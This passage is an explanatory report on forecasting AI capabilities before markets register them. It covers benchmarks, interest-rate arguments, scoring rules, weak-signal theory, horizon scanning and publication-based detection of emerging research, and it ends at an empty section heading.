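# Forecasting AI capabilities before markets register them

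## Capabilities, markets and what a forecast states

AI capability forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do in the future. Governments use the estimates to time safety rules, and companies use them to plan research. Much of the work concerns capabilities that nobody sells yet, so the usual evidence about a technology, such as who buys it and at what price, does not exist. Forecasters instead rely on research papers, test scores, trends in computing power and expert judgement.

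In this report, a *capability* is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone sells or uses it. *Adoption* means that people and organisations regularly use the capability. A *commercial signal* is evidence from markets, such as revenue, prices, customers or investment. A laboratory can have a capable system without releasing it, and a product can sell well using a capability that is several years old.

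The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. Language models largely drafted the report, and its human authors checked it. Computer scientists mostly forecast existence and economists mostly forecast effects. One expert may therefore predict artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, another may predict no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right.

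### From research paper to revenue

The earliest public evidence of a capability is usually a research paper, which reports a result under conditions the researchers chose. A demonstration shows that a system did something at least once, but not how often it fails. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, is more informative because researchers can run it on successive models and plot a capability trajectory. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Sarma and colleagues trace a rise from about 44% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024. Benchmark scores can mislead, however, because a model's training data may have included the questions. Investment can come at any stage. Users and revenue tend to come last, and they are the best evidence that someone finds a capability valuable.

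GPT-2 and ChatGPT show how far apart in time the stages can be. OpenAI made both using language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text.

| Date | What OpenAI published or showed | What a customer could buy |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 paper, with a small version of the model | Nothing |
| November 2019 | The full GPT-2 model, free to download | Nothing |
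| January 2020 | Paper on scaling laws: prediction error falls in a regular way as models, data and computing power grow | Nothing |
| May–June 2020 | GPT-3 paper; over 100 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-2 | Developer access, by waiting list |
| Early 2022 | Paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, using human ratings | Developer access, with no waiting list |
| June 2022 | – | GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model, at $10 a month |
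| November 2022 | ChatGPT, free to the public | A ChatGPT subscription, from February 2023 |

Research papers available in mid-2020 showed that a single model could translate, answer questions and write passable prose after seeing a few examples, and that larger models would probably do better. Someone looking only at sales figures from that summer would have seen a minor tool for programmers. ChatGPT later reached 100 million users within two months of launch. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model months before the launch, which added a chat window and free access. The jump in users reflected a change in adoption, so a forecaster who treated it as the arrival of the capability would have dated the capability too late.

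Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after GPT-2, was an early commercial signal, but outsiders couldn't tell from it which abilities would appear or when. Some forecasters also changed their views before ChatGPT was released. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about whether human-level AI would exist before 2040. The crowd's probability rose steeply from January to June 2022, and again after ChatGPT appeared. The accuracy of these forecasts can't be judged yet because the deadline is still far off. GPT-2 is also a selective example, since people remember it because of what followed, and plenty of other research from 2019 led nowhere. The difficulty of telling at the time which research will matter is the problem of weak signals, meaning early and incomplete evidence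 whose importance is still unclear.

### What market data leave out

Revenue lags capability because a company has to build and price a product, and buyers then have to reorganize their work around it. Sarma and colleagues note that in American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. The same lag can't be assumed for AI, because software spreads faster than electric motors did, as ChatGPT's adoption in its first two months showed.

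Revenue lags capabilities, and it also depends on competition, regulation and pricing; a firm that halves its price may earn less while people use its system more. Share prices reflect expectations, but about profits rather than capabilities. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that even a correct belief in powerful AI has no clear effect on share prices, because faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, and a risk of human extinction lowers the value of everything. Andrews and Farboodi checked the S&P 500 index and the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia around 30 dates on which leading laboratories released major models, from November 2022 to December 2025. Apart from brief stretches early in the period they examined, both moved about as they did around randomly drawn dates.

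### Investment and interest rates as forecasts

Many economists think this undersells markets. People who commit money have to form a view of the future, and some commit it years before any revenue arrives. Chip orders are the clearest example, because a company must buy chips before it can train models on them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined guidance for the full year was $720–740 billion. AI explains the growth in spending, though not all of the spending is for AI.

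Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to infer the forecast implied by such numbers. Firms that spend on this scale risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, so they calculate how large a productivity boom would justify the spending. In their model, productivity in the AI sector has to multiply by about 2.7, which adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. That range is wide enough to fit almost any opinion about AI, and because it measures income, nobody can infer from it what the systems will be able to do. Sarma and colleagues add that the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, so the spending does not independently confirm them, and that a firm may invest mainly because it fears a rival will get there first.

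The more ambitious argument concerns interest rates. Chow and colleagues made it in January 2023, about *transformative AI*, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. If people expect to be far richer in thirty years, they have less reason to save now. If they expect to be dead, they also have less reason to save. Either way lenders become scarce and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) goes up. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, expresses this:

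r = ρ + σg

In the equation r = ρ + σg, r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including the chance of death), g is expected growth in consumption, and σ measures how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common benchmark for an AI-driven growth explosion, gives 31%. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. So either investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, or they had badly mispriced the bonds.

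*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version by the same three researchers, supports the link with data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of inflation expectations from 89 countries. Higher real interest rates have tended to come before higher growth, but the observations overlap in time and none comes from a period of anything like explosive growth.

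The figure of 31% assumes that investors are certain of 30% growth. Suppose instead that they give a 10% chance to thirty years of 30% growth and a 90% chance to ordinary growth of 2%. The 30-year real rate is then only about 3.35%, well below the 5.8% or so that averaging the growth rates would suggest. A bond that pays out in a world of vast wealth is worth next to nothing to its holder, so the bond's price depends almost entirely on the ordinary future. At even odds the rate is about 5.3%. With no chance of an AI boom, the formula gives 3%, which already misses the observed rate by 1.4 points, four times what the 10% chance would add. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors as a group were not confident of an imminent growth explosion, but they are not enough to distinguish a 10% chance from none.

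The rate has since risen. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from 31 March, Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still far below what a forecast of 30% growth would imply. Sources disagree about why it rose. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links high real borrowing costs to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments, which would mean the rise reflects current borrowing. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, attributes the rise to public deficits, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell in early November. Yet MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields tumbled during October's AI sell-off, as investors fled to government bonds, and later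 climbed on worries about inflation.

A deeper problem is that the effect may run the other way. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on US government bonds fell around their 30 release dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The drop was concentrated in the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI closer. Under the simplest model, this would mean that good news about AI lowered expected growth or the chance of some extreme outcome, which is hard to believe as a full explanation.

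Other explanations still assume faster growth but drop the simple model. Caleb Maresca, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), lets people differ in what they own. If the gains go to shareholders while the people who set the price of safe bonds fall behind, the safe interest rate can drop to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue that faster growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue a lot and spending only a little. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt. Andrews and Farboodi doubt that this explains their own result, since the price of insurance against a US default showed no matching pattern.

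Another objection is that the best-informed people may never trade on what they know, because an investor who is sure that AI will bring either extinction or abundance gains little from a bet that pays out afterwards. The reply is that such a bet can pay out earlier if other investors come to share that view in time, but the investor is then betting on whether they will.

Interest rates bear only on whether investors broadly expect an economic explosion or a catastrophe, and even then it is uncertain whether those expectations would raise or lower rates. The prospect of a model proving a hard theorem next year is too small to affect them noticeably.

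### Forecasting and foresight

A forecast, in the strict sense used here, assigns a probability to a defined event. Foresight prepares for several possible futures without necessarily saying which is most likely. Not everyone draws this distinction. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* counts scenarios as a method of technology forecasting, along with expert judgement, trend extrapolation and models. It also argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, and that accuracy is desirable but not strictly required.

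That standard suits foresight well. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners prepare for plausible and grave contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. The standard is risky for forecasts, because almost any prediction can be said to have informed somebody. Conditional questions combine foresight and forecasting. An official learns little from a 20% chance of some event until a forecaster also estimates how a particular policy would change it.

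### How to state a forecast, and how to score it

"AI will be good at mathematics by 2028" is not yet a forecast, because two people could look at the same results in 2028 and disagree about whether it came true. *Resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding this. They specify the test, the score, the deadline and the judge. They should also cover awkward cases, such as whether a model counts if its developer never releases it, which determines whether the question is about capability or availability. Wording can shift forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

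Once the event is defined, a forecaster can look for a *base rate*, which is how often such events have happened in a set of comparable past cases, the *reference class*. For example, the question might be whether Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI will release a major model next month. Andrews and Farboodi list 30 release dates within 38 months, or about 0.79 a month. If releases arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a given month is about 55%. But releases were more frequent towards the end of the period, so a reference class drawn from 2025 alone would give a higher figure. The data don't determine which class to use, and an unprecedented event may have no good reference class.

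*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of the events a forecaster puts at 10%, about one in ten should occur. Checking calibration takes many resolved questions. Even then, a forecaster who repeats the base rate every time can be well calibrated without telling anyone anything new.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If one forecaster gives a new capability a 10% chance of arriving by the deadline and another gives it 25%, they score (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56 if it arrives, and 0.01 and 0.06 if it does not. The more confident forecast therefore scores 0.25 worse if the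 capability arrives but only 0.05 better if it does not.

Over many questions, a forecaster gets the lowest, and so best, expected score by stating the true probability, so the scoring rule gives no reason to move a forecast up or down. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 25%, the second scores better in the long run when such events happen more than 17.5% of the time. A small sample may not show who is better, because a single event can change the order. If one event happens in ten such questions, the 10% forecaster is ahead with an average score of 0.09 to the other's 0.11. If two happen, the 25% forecaster is ahead with 0.16 to 0.17.

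## How organisations look for weak signals, and why they dismiss them

In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), the management theorist Igor Ansoff pointed out that most of the firms surprised by the 1973 oil crisis already had modern forecasting systems. Commentators had blamed earlier surprises on the lack of such systems. Ansoff saw a dilemma in how companies plan. A company that waits for precise information will keep being surprised, while one that plans on vague information ends up with a vague plan. He proposed that companies start responding while the information is still vague, with cheap steps that keep other options open, and commit more as the information becomes more precise.

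Ansoff called this vague, early information weak signals. The GPT-2 paper was one in February 2019.

### Five states of knowledge

*Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning* (Hiltunen, 2010) reproduces a version of Ansoff's scheme from the 1980s. The scheme has five states of knowledge and six responses, which range from watching the environment to carrying out full action plans. The table applies them to an invented company that sells programming courses.

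| State of knowledge | What the company knows | A response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of turbulence | AI may somehow disturb the business | Have someone follow the research |
| Known source | The change will come from language models that write code | Work out which courses would suffer and which might gain |
| Concrete shape | The models can solve beginners' exercises | Avoid long contracts tied to beginners' courses; train teachers in several subjects |
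| Developed response | The company has designed a course on working with coding assistants | Hire and train staff for the new course |
| Forecastable outcome | A pilot shows how many students enrol and what they pay | Launch the course and close the old ones |

The pairing in the table is approximate because Ansoff's matrix marks a whole region of feasible responses. The last row requires sales from the pilot, which are a commercial signal. Someone forecasting a capability before markets register it is mostly working in the first three rows, where the company can watch, take stock and stay flexible but has little basis for a big commitment.

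The scheme is hard to use because, as Hiltunen notes, it is difficult to label the strength of a real signal. Hiltunen also cites a complaint by the researcher Nikander that Ansoff gave no research basis for his ideas. Holopainen and Toivonen, in *Weak signals*, say the concept also lacked an accurate definition at first, though later writers supplied many. Van Veen (2020), in *Straws That Tell the Wind*, collected 68 descriptions and used them to define weakness as the distance between new information and what its recipient already knows. By that definition, the same paper can be a weak signal to a bank manager and a strong one to a machine-learning researcher. Two managers in one firm may therefore be in different rows of Ansoff's table at the same time, and will disagree about how much to spend.

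### Why most alarms are false

Small first steps also make sense because important changes are rare. Suppose a scanner looks at 1,000 developments in a year, of which 10 will turn out to matter. The scanner flags 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50, for a total of roughly 58 alarms. Its *recall*, the share of important developments it caught, is 80%, but its *precision*, the share of alarms that were right, is only about 14%.

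| Case | Alarms | Real changes caught, out of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner above | 57.5 | 8 | 14% |
| The scanner catches every real change | 59.5 | 10 | 17% |
| The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% | 17.9 | 8 | 45% |
| A second, equally good scanner rechecks every alarm | 8.9 | 6.4 | 72% |

Catching more of the real changes barely improves precision, because the false alarms come from a much larger pool. A second check improves it a lot but discards some real changes. The 72% holds only if the second scanner's mistakes are independent of the first's, which is an optimistic assumption for two colleagues with the same training.

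Scanning can still be worthwhile at a precision of 14%. Someone has to investigate about seven alarms to find one that matters, so a real find must be worth more than the effort of investigating all seven. That will often be true if investigating means reading the papers behind an alarm, but not if the organisation rebuilds a product line each time. All these numbers are invented, and few real scanners could supply their own, because they would have to keep track of the developments they never flagged.

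### Three filters

Any organisation has to discard most of the information it comes across. Ansoff described three filters that information passes through before anyone acts on it.

The *surveillance filter* is the choice of where and how to look. A company that reads only trade magazines and its own sales reports won't come across a machine-learning paper. In *Where Do Future-Oriented People Find Weak Signals?*, Hiltunen (2007) asked 121 futurists and people in related work which sources they rated highly. Scientists and researchers came first, followed by futurists, colleagues, academic journals and the reports of research institutes. The respondents were volunteers, and their ratings may not reflect how often the sources had been right.

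The *mentality filter* is the set of assumptions that managers have built up from experience. Information blocked by this filter does reach them, but they judge it irrelevant or implausible.

The *power filter*, described in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006), is the tendency of managers to ignore or delay news of changes that would make them less important. The head of a translation department, for instance, has a personal reason to doubt a report that language models translate well. The paper also draws on earlier work by Debackere and Rappa, who found that new technologies typically begin with a few enthusiasts. These enthusiasts face criticism from their peers and struggle for funding, so some carry on without their managers' full knowledge. Opinion in the field may later change quite quickly, giving the firms that tolerated the early work a head start.

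Van Veen's experiments suggest why managers find it hard to think past their own assumptions. She gave weak signals to 20 Dutch top managers and coded 208 observations of how they interpreted them. The further a signal lay from what managers knew, the less they interpreted it, apparently because they had less knowledge to work with. Earlier literature had implied that unfamiliar signals need more thought. The finding is a correlation in a small sample. In a separate study, 13 managers who looked back on signals they had missed or read correctly gave advice that fits this finding. They recommended searching deliberately for unfamiliar information, using a wide range of sources, and waiting to interpret the information until several people had given their views.

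### Changing how a company collects signals

Ilmola and Kuusi tested whether a company can loosen these filters by collecting signals differently. In spring 2004 they invited 170 managers and senior experts at a global energy company to submit observations anonymously through a website. They randomly divided the participants into four groups. They asked two groups an open question about anything in the business environment that could challenge the company's strategy, and the other two a narrower question about new opportunities. 130 people submitted 342 signals.

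Each employee then rated how relevant a random selection of 40 signals was to the company's future. The signals that nearly everyone found relevant largely described the existing strategy. The researchers picked those with a low average rating and wide disagreement as potential weak signals, because a few people had seen something in them that the rest had not.

The groups next used weak signals to describe possible futures. People who wrote scenarios individually on the website covered an average of 8.7 issues per scenario, and 40% of their ideas were radical. A group that held one workshop averaged 6.3 issues, and one of its six descriptions was radical. A group that held two workshops averaged four issues. All four of its descriptions were about production, and its members had deleted the parts that did not fit. The fourth group ended up doing a different task, so its results are not comparable.

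The wording of the question mattered less. The narrow question drew about 27% fewer signals than the open one, but they were almost as varied. The three most common categories made up 53% of answers to the open question and 56.5% of answers to the narrow one.

*Information filters as one of the means of managing strategic fit*, a later paper by Ilmola-Sheppard and Kuusi, compares the energy company with three other organisations: a technology company, a consulting firm and the team building ATLAS, a particle detector at the CERN laboratory in Geneva. Anonymous online collection produced more varied results than meetings in both cases that tested it. Open questions helped in three cases, though only weakly at the energy company. A more diverse group of participants helped at ATLAS but made no difference at the technology company, where the participants in the two processes were too similar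 for a proper test. At the consulting firm, employees with many outside contacts raised more varied themes than those who dealt mainly with colleagues.

These studies measured how varied the signals were, and nobody later checked which ones had come true, so a procedure that encouraged people to submit noise would also have scored well. The researchers had developed the web tool themselves. Working alone, working online and staying anonymous also mostly went together, so it's hard to say which made the difference. Managers can still dismiss inconvenient signals when a web tool is used. At the technology company, 30 senior scientists contributed 273 possible signals, and three group leaders and the unit's manager cut these to 52 before the other researchers rated them.

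### A horizon scan, step by step

Horizon scanning is an organised search for weak signals, followed by sorting and ranking. Conservation biologists led by William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge have run a scan every year since 2009, and they publish the procedure in detail. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the seventeenth.

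1. **Collecting.** Each of 26 panellists (scientists, practitioners and policymakers) put forward two to five little-known issues that might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. They consulted about 700 people and came back with 96 issues.
2. **Tidying.** The organisers removed six issues about current funding politics and merged duplicates, which left 88.
3. **Scoring alone.** Each panellist confidentially gave every issue a score from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, a 1 meant that an issue was either well known or unlikely to have much effect, and 1,000 that it was poorly known and likely to have a substantial one. Panellists got the list in one of three different orders, because people tire of scoring.
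4. **Shortlisting.** The organisers converted the scores to ranks and took the top issues. They replaced one that an earlier scan had covered and one that raised ethical concerns. Three more looked too familiar, since over 55% of the panel had heard of each, but panellists could argue for exceptions and saved one issue that way. The shortlist had 35 issues.
5. **Checking.** Each panellist studied four or five issues that other people had submitted.
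6. **Discussing and scoring again.** At a workshop in September 2025 the panel debated each issue and scored it straight afterwards. The 15 issues with the highest median ranks made the final list.

One of the 15 is about appetite-suppressing drugs. People who take them seem to eat less beef, so wide use could slow the clearing of land for pasture, although nobody has yet documented a change in land use. Others include low-power AI chips that compute with light and mirror-image versions of biological molecules.

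The list leaves out cuts to research and conservation budgets because everyone on the panel already knew about them. It therefore doesn't show the biggest threats to wildlife, and it isn't presented as doing so. What counts as new also depends on who is on the panel, as van Veen's definition would suggest. Artificial superintelligence made the list in 2016, when it was an old subject among computer scientists.

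Using ranks and medians stops one panellist with extreme scores from deciding the outcome. If five panellists rank an issue 3rd, 5th, 6th, 8th and 80th, the mean rank is about 20 but the median is 6, so the dissenter has little effect. But an issue ranked 1st, 60th, 61st, 62nd and 70th has a median of 61 and drops out, even if the person who put it first is the only one who understands it. Ilmola and Kuusi looked for this pattern of low average support and strong disagreement. A scan of AI capabilities that used only the median could easily miss a result that one specialist takes seriously, so it would be sensible to publish the most disputed issues alongside the selected ones.

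How broadly an issue is worded also affects its score. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* applied the same procedure with 27 participants, and warns that a broad issue, such as regulation of the whole field, usually outscores a specific one because it contains many smaller issues. "AI will change science" would presumably outscore "AI will prove theorems in number theory" for the same reason, though the broader statement is far less useful to a forecaster.

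Outside conservation, practice varies a lot. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning*, a guide for policymakers, draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by bodies ranging from government units to international initiatives. It covers the use of AI to analyse material, reports that early signals remain hard to interpret, and calls for robust standards. Text-mining software can cover far more documents than a panel, but *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* notes that experts can pick up ideas that are not yet online or have no established search term. Sutherland and colleagues discovered before their workshop that panellists had used generative AI to prepare two of the issues. They gave both issues extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15.

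### How the flagged issues turned out

The conservation scans are published and dated, so anyone can compare them with what happened later. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) did this in *Ten years on* for the 15 topics in the first scan, from 2009. They judged that five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three had not emerged.

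Precision is 33% (5 of 15) if only widespread effects count as a success, and 73% (11 of 15) if moderate effects count too. Either figure is defensible because the original scan included no threshold for success. It also included no probabilities, so a Brier score can't be calculated.

The people who ran the scan also graded its results, which is a weakness. They relied on scientific literature and news coverage, which are better evidence of how much attention an issue received than of its effects on wildlife. They also found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues and more involved in them, but the scan may have contributed to that.

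A bigger gap is that the review covers only the topics on the list. Nobody counted the important developments of that decade that the panel missed, so its recall is unknown. The review also leaves out the candidates that the panel considered and rejected. If those became important about as often as the chosen ones, the scoring and discussion did not improve the selection. A fair test would have outsiders grade chosen and rejected issues together, without knowing which were which. For the 2026 scan, that would mean following up both the 15 issues chosen at the workshop and the 20 rejected there.

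The 2026 scan looks back at six issues from 2016 and counts artificial superintelligence as one that has developed rapidly. Its evidence is that conservationists now use AI to identify species and process images and sound recordings. That is real progress, but it is a long way from what most people mean by superintelligence. Because the 2016 panel set no resolution criteria, nobody can settle whether it was right.

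The other issue was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice retreats. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans it for at least 16 years. The feared harm has not occurred, so a simple count would classify the warning as a false alarm, but the warning may have been correct and the agreement may have prevented the harm. *Competitive intelligence and strategic surprises* (Silberzahn & Jones, 2012) describes a similar military case, in which Israel learned that Egypt was about to invade and deterred it by going on full alert. In this account, Israeli officials then dismissed the episode as a false alarm and paid less attention to the next warning, before the Yom Kippur War of 1973.

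Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) concludes that horizon scanning is meant to improve preparedness rather than accuracy. That is a reasonable standard for a conservation charity choosing what to read up on, but it is too lenient for forecasting, as is the National Academies' test of whether a forecast led to better decisions. A forecaster can still take questions from such a list and give each one a deadline, a threshold and a probability.

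### Do weak signals only look obvious afterwards?

Histories of surprise often include a warning that somebody ignored. Two months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, an FBI agent in Arizona reported suspicious students at a flight school and recommended a national investigation, which his superiors did not pursue. Silberzahn (2023), in *Why you should not rely on weak signals to predict the future*, argues that their decision was understandable at the time, although it looked like incompetence after the attacks. FBI agents come across strange behaviour every day, and they also had drug trafficking, bank robberies and violence to deal with. People remember the report, like the GPT-2 paper, because of what happened afterwards.

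The 2008 financial crisis is a harder case for the sceptics, because a few people seem to have read the signs in advance. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Sense of Weak Signals* dates danger signs in the American housing market to 2001, and names Lehman Brothers and Northern Rock among the firms that largely ignored them. Some investors did act in time, and made money by betting against mortgage-backed securities. But some investor is always betting on a crash, so those who profit when one comes will look far-sighted even if they were only lucky.

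Examples chosen after the outcome is known can't show whether weak signals were recognisable in advance. A dated list of every signal a scan considered, including those it rejected, could show this because the list is fixed before anyone knows the outcome. The conservation scans provide part of such a list by publishing the signals they selected. The hindsight objection is therefore strong against most of the famous examples, but much weaker against a scan that keeps complete records.

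### Missing data or missing hypotheses?

Silberzahn & Jones object that organisations usually have the data already but lack the idea that would make sense of it. Their main example is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter found that American analysts had broken secret Japanese codes and had access to a huge variety of information, in conditions she called "close to ideal". According to Silberzahn, the navy thought an attack on Pearl Harbor absurd because the base was thousands of miles from Japan, at the limit of the range of ships at the time, and attacking so powerful a country seemed suicidal. The navy even rejected a proposed exercise on the subject in the spring of 1941. Wohlstetter concluded that picking out signals from noise is "very much aided by hypotheses".

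If that is right, collecting more signals may make things worse, because analysts who don't know what they are looking for have more to sort. It also lets opponents plant false signals. Silberzahn & Jones report that Osama bin Laden, knowing that others were listening, used to hint to visitors that something important was about to happen, and then nothing did. Readers of AI news face a milder version of this problem when companies hint at what their unreleased models can do.

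A defender of scanning can accept most of this. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times* draws on research into 118 companies and finds that what distinguishes the most vigilant ones is how they decide where to look, rather than their tools. They first consider where relevant signals might come from, often outside their usual territory, and then write questions to direct their attention, which serve the same purpose as Silberzahn & Jones' hypotheses.

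A horizon scan can also produce hypotheses. The link from appetite-suppressing drugs to pasture is a conjecture about cause and effect, and nobody would have found it by collecting more data on forests. Scans that ask hundreds of people for such ideas partly address the kind of failure that occurred at Pearl Harbor, provided that the panel doesn't vote down whatever seems absurd. Silberzahn & Jones call monitoring "necessary and useful", and ask organisations to examine their own assumptions at least as carefully. By 2023 Silberzahn had become more doubtful, describing the practical scope of weak signals as limited and their use as risky.

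Guiding questions have a drawback too, because a firm that looks only for what it already suspects will miss other signals. The energy company got fewer signals when it asked a narrower question. A sensible compromise is to ask open questions first, then turn the most interesting answers into specific questions. Someone who asks whether language models could prove new theorems, for example, knows which papers to read and which results would count against the idea.

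## Detecting emerging research from publication data

Text-mining software can sort tens of millions of papers and patents into topics and flag those that seem about to grow. The results are easier to check than those of most horizon scans, because anyone can count a few years later how many papers were published on each flagged topic. However, the number of papers is only indirect evidence of what a technology can do.

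### What counts as an emerging technology

The usual definition of an emerging technology comes from Rotolo, Hicks and Martin's *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015). It has five parts: radical novelty, relatively fast growth, lasting coherence, a prominent impact on the economy or society, and uncertainty about how the technology will develop. Publication data can show growth and, more roughly, novelty and coherence. Most of the impact lies in the future, so nobody can measure it when the technology is first detected.

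Researchers rely on publication volume and growth to detect emerging topics. *Emerging and established topics in drone research* (2026) describes an established topic as one with many papers over a long period, and a weak signal as one with few papers but a high growth rate.

From 2011 to 2017, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition) to automate the search for emerging technologies. Its central hypothesis, according to IARPA's *FUSE* page, was that these technologies leave visible traces in papers and patents. *Emergence Scoring to Identify Frontier R&D Topics and Key Players* (Porter, Garner and colleagues) lists the programme's four criteria as novelty, persistence, growth, and a community of researchers who connect with one another. The persistence criterion is meant to exclude cases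 like cold fusion, which attracted a rush of research in 1989 that mostly ended after other laboratories failed to reproduce the result.

Novelty and persistence conflict, because a topic that has persisted for several years is no longer very new. Porter and colleagues, who took part in FUSE, score terms over ten years of data because shorter periods gave noisy results. They concede that they are "probably tracking prominence rather than emergence of ideas".

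### From papers to a list of topics

Software that detects emerging research first has to group related papers. It can use citations, on the assumption that researchers working on the same problem cite each other, and add each new paper to the cluster that most of its references belong to. It can also compare the text of the papers, but this is difficult because an idea can have several names, and those names can also mean other things. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, traced the early history of the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in a medical database that had tagged papers automatically. Of the first 34 records, 26 were wrong because "SOF", the drug's abbreviation, also stands for a fluid in which biologists grow embryos.

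The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), uses the text approach. For its first list, published in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Joanny et al., 2019), the JRC built a dictionary of more than four million terms from recent papers, then retrieved every paper since 1996 that matched each term. It ranked the terms by *activeness*, the share of those papers published in the most recent years. If 90 of the 120 papers on a term date from the last three years, its activeness is 75%. The JRC dropped terms that had very few papers or whose papers had little in common, and removed spelling mistakes and other errors by hand. The final list had 256 signals, including brain organoids and 5G security.

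Later lists followed much the same procedure. *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025) presents the 2024 list, which has 221 signals in 12 areas and also draws on patents. A large share of patents suggests that a technology is moving towards the market, so this part of the method already uses something close to a commercial indicator.

A new topic is hard to detect with either approach because its first paper has no cluster to join. *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers* (2026) examines papers that fit no existing topic. Some stay isolated, some later join an established topic, and some precede a new one. The last group was predictable on the day of publication from a paper's text, its position relative to other papers and how people first shared it online. This held even when the test used only earlier years to predict later ones.

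### Deciding what counts as a success

FUSE struggled to find a rule for judging whether a flag was right. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) calls this the programme's main challenge; Murdick was the programme's founding manager. The teams tried comparing their rankings with expert opinion, and later with how often researchers went on to use a term. The software's intended output also changed. In 2013, IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* page described a system for nominating groups of documents, but the later page describes one for nominating technical terms. Small numbers were also a problem, since a topic that goes from two papers to six has tripled.

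The programme eventually borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. When meteorologists warn of a major storm three days ahead, they are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that occur. The *Critical Success Index* (CSI) combines both kinds of error:

CSI = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct alarms (true positives), FP the number of false alarms (false positives), and FN the number of missed events (false negatives). Suppose there are 100 storms and meteorologists issue 150 warnings, 50 of them correct. They have raised 100 false alarms and missed 50 storms, so the CSI is 50 / (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%, which FUSE used as its pass mark.

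The formula leaves out cases where nobody issued a warning and nothing happened, which is sensible for rare events. If 4% of topics take off, a program that never flags anything is right 96% of the time, but its CSI is zero. Flagging every topic gives a CSI equal to the base rate, so a CSI of 25% is much harder to reach when 4% of topics take off than when 14% do. The index also gives missed events and false alarms equal weight, although they rarely do equal harm.

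The JRC lists have no such rule. Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues (2022), in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies in 2021*, warn that some of their 93 signals may never lead to a new technology, but don't estimate how many. In September 2026 Gracia looked for commercial providers or public programmes that publish evaluations of their own past lists, and found none.

### How often the flags are right

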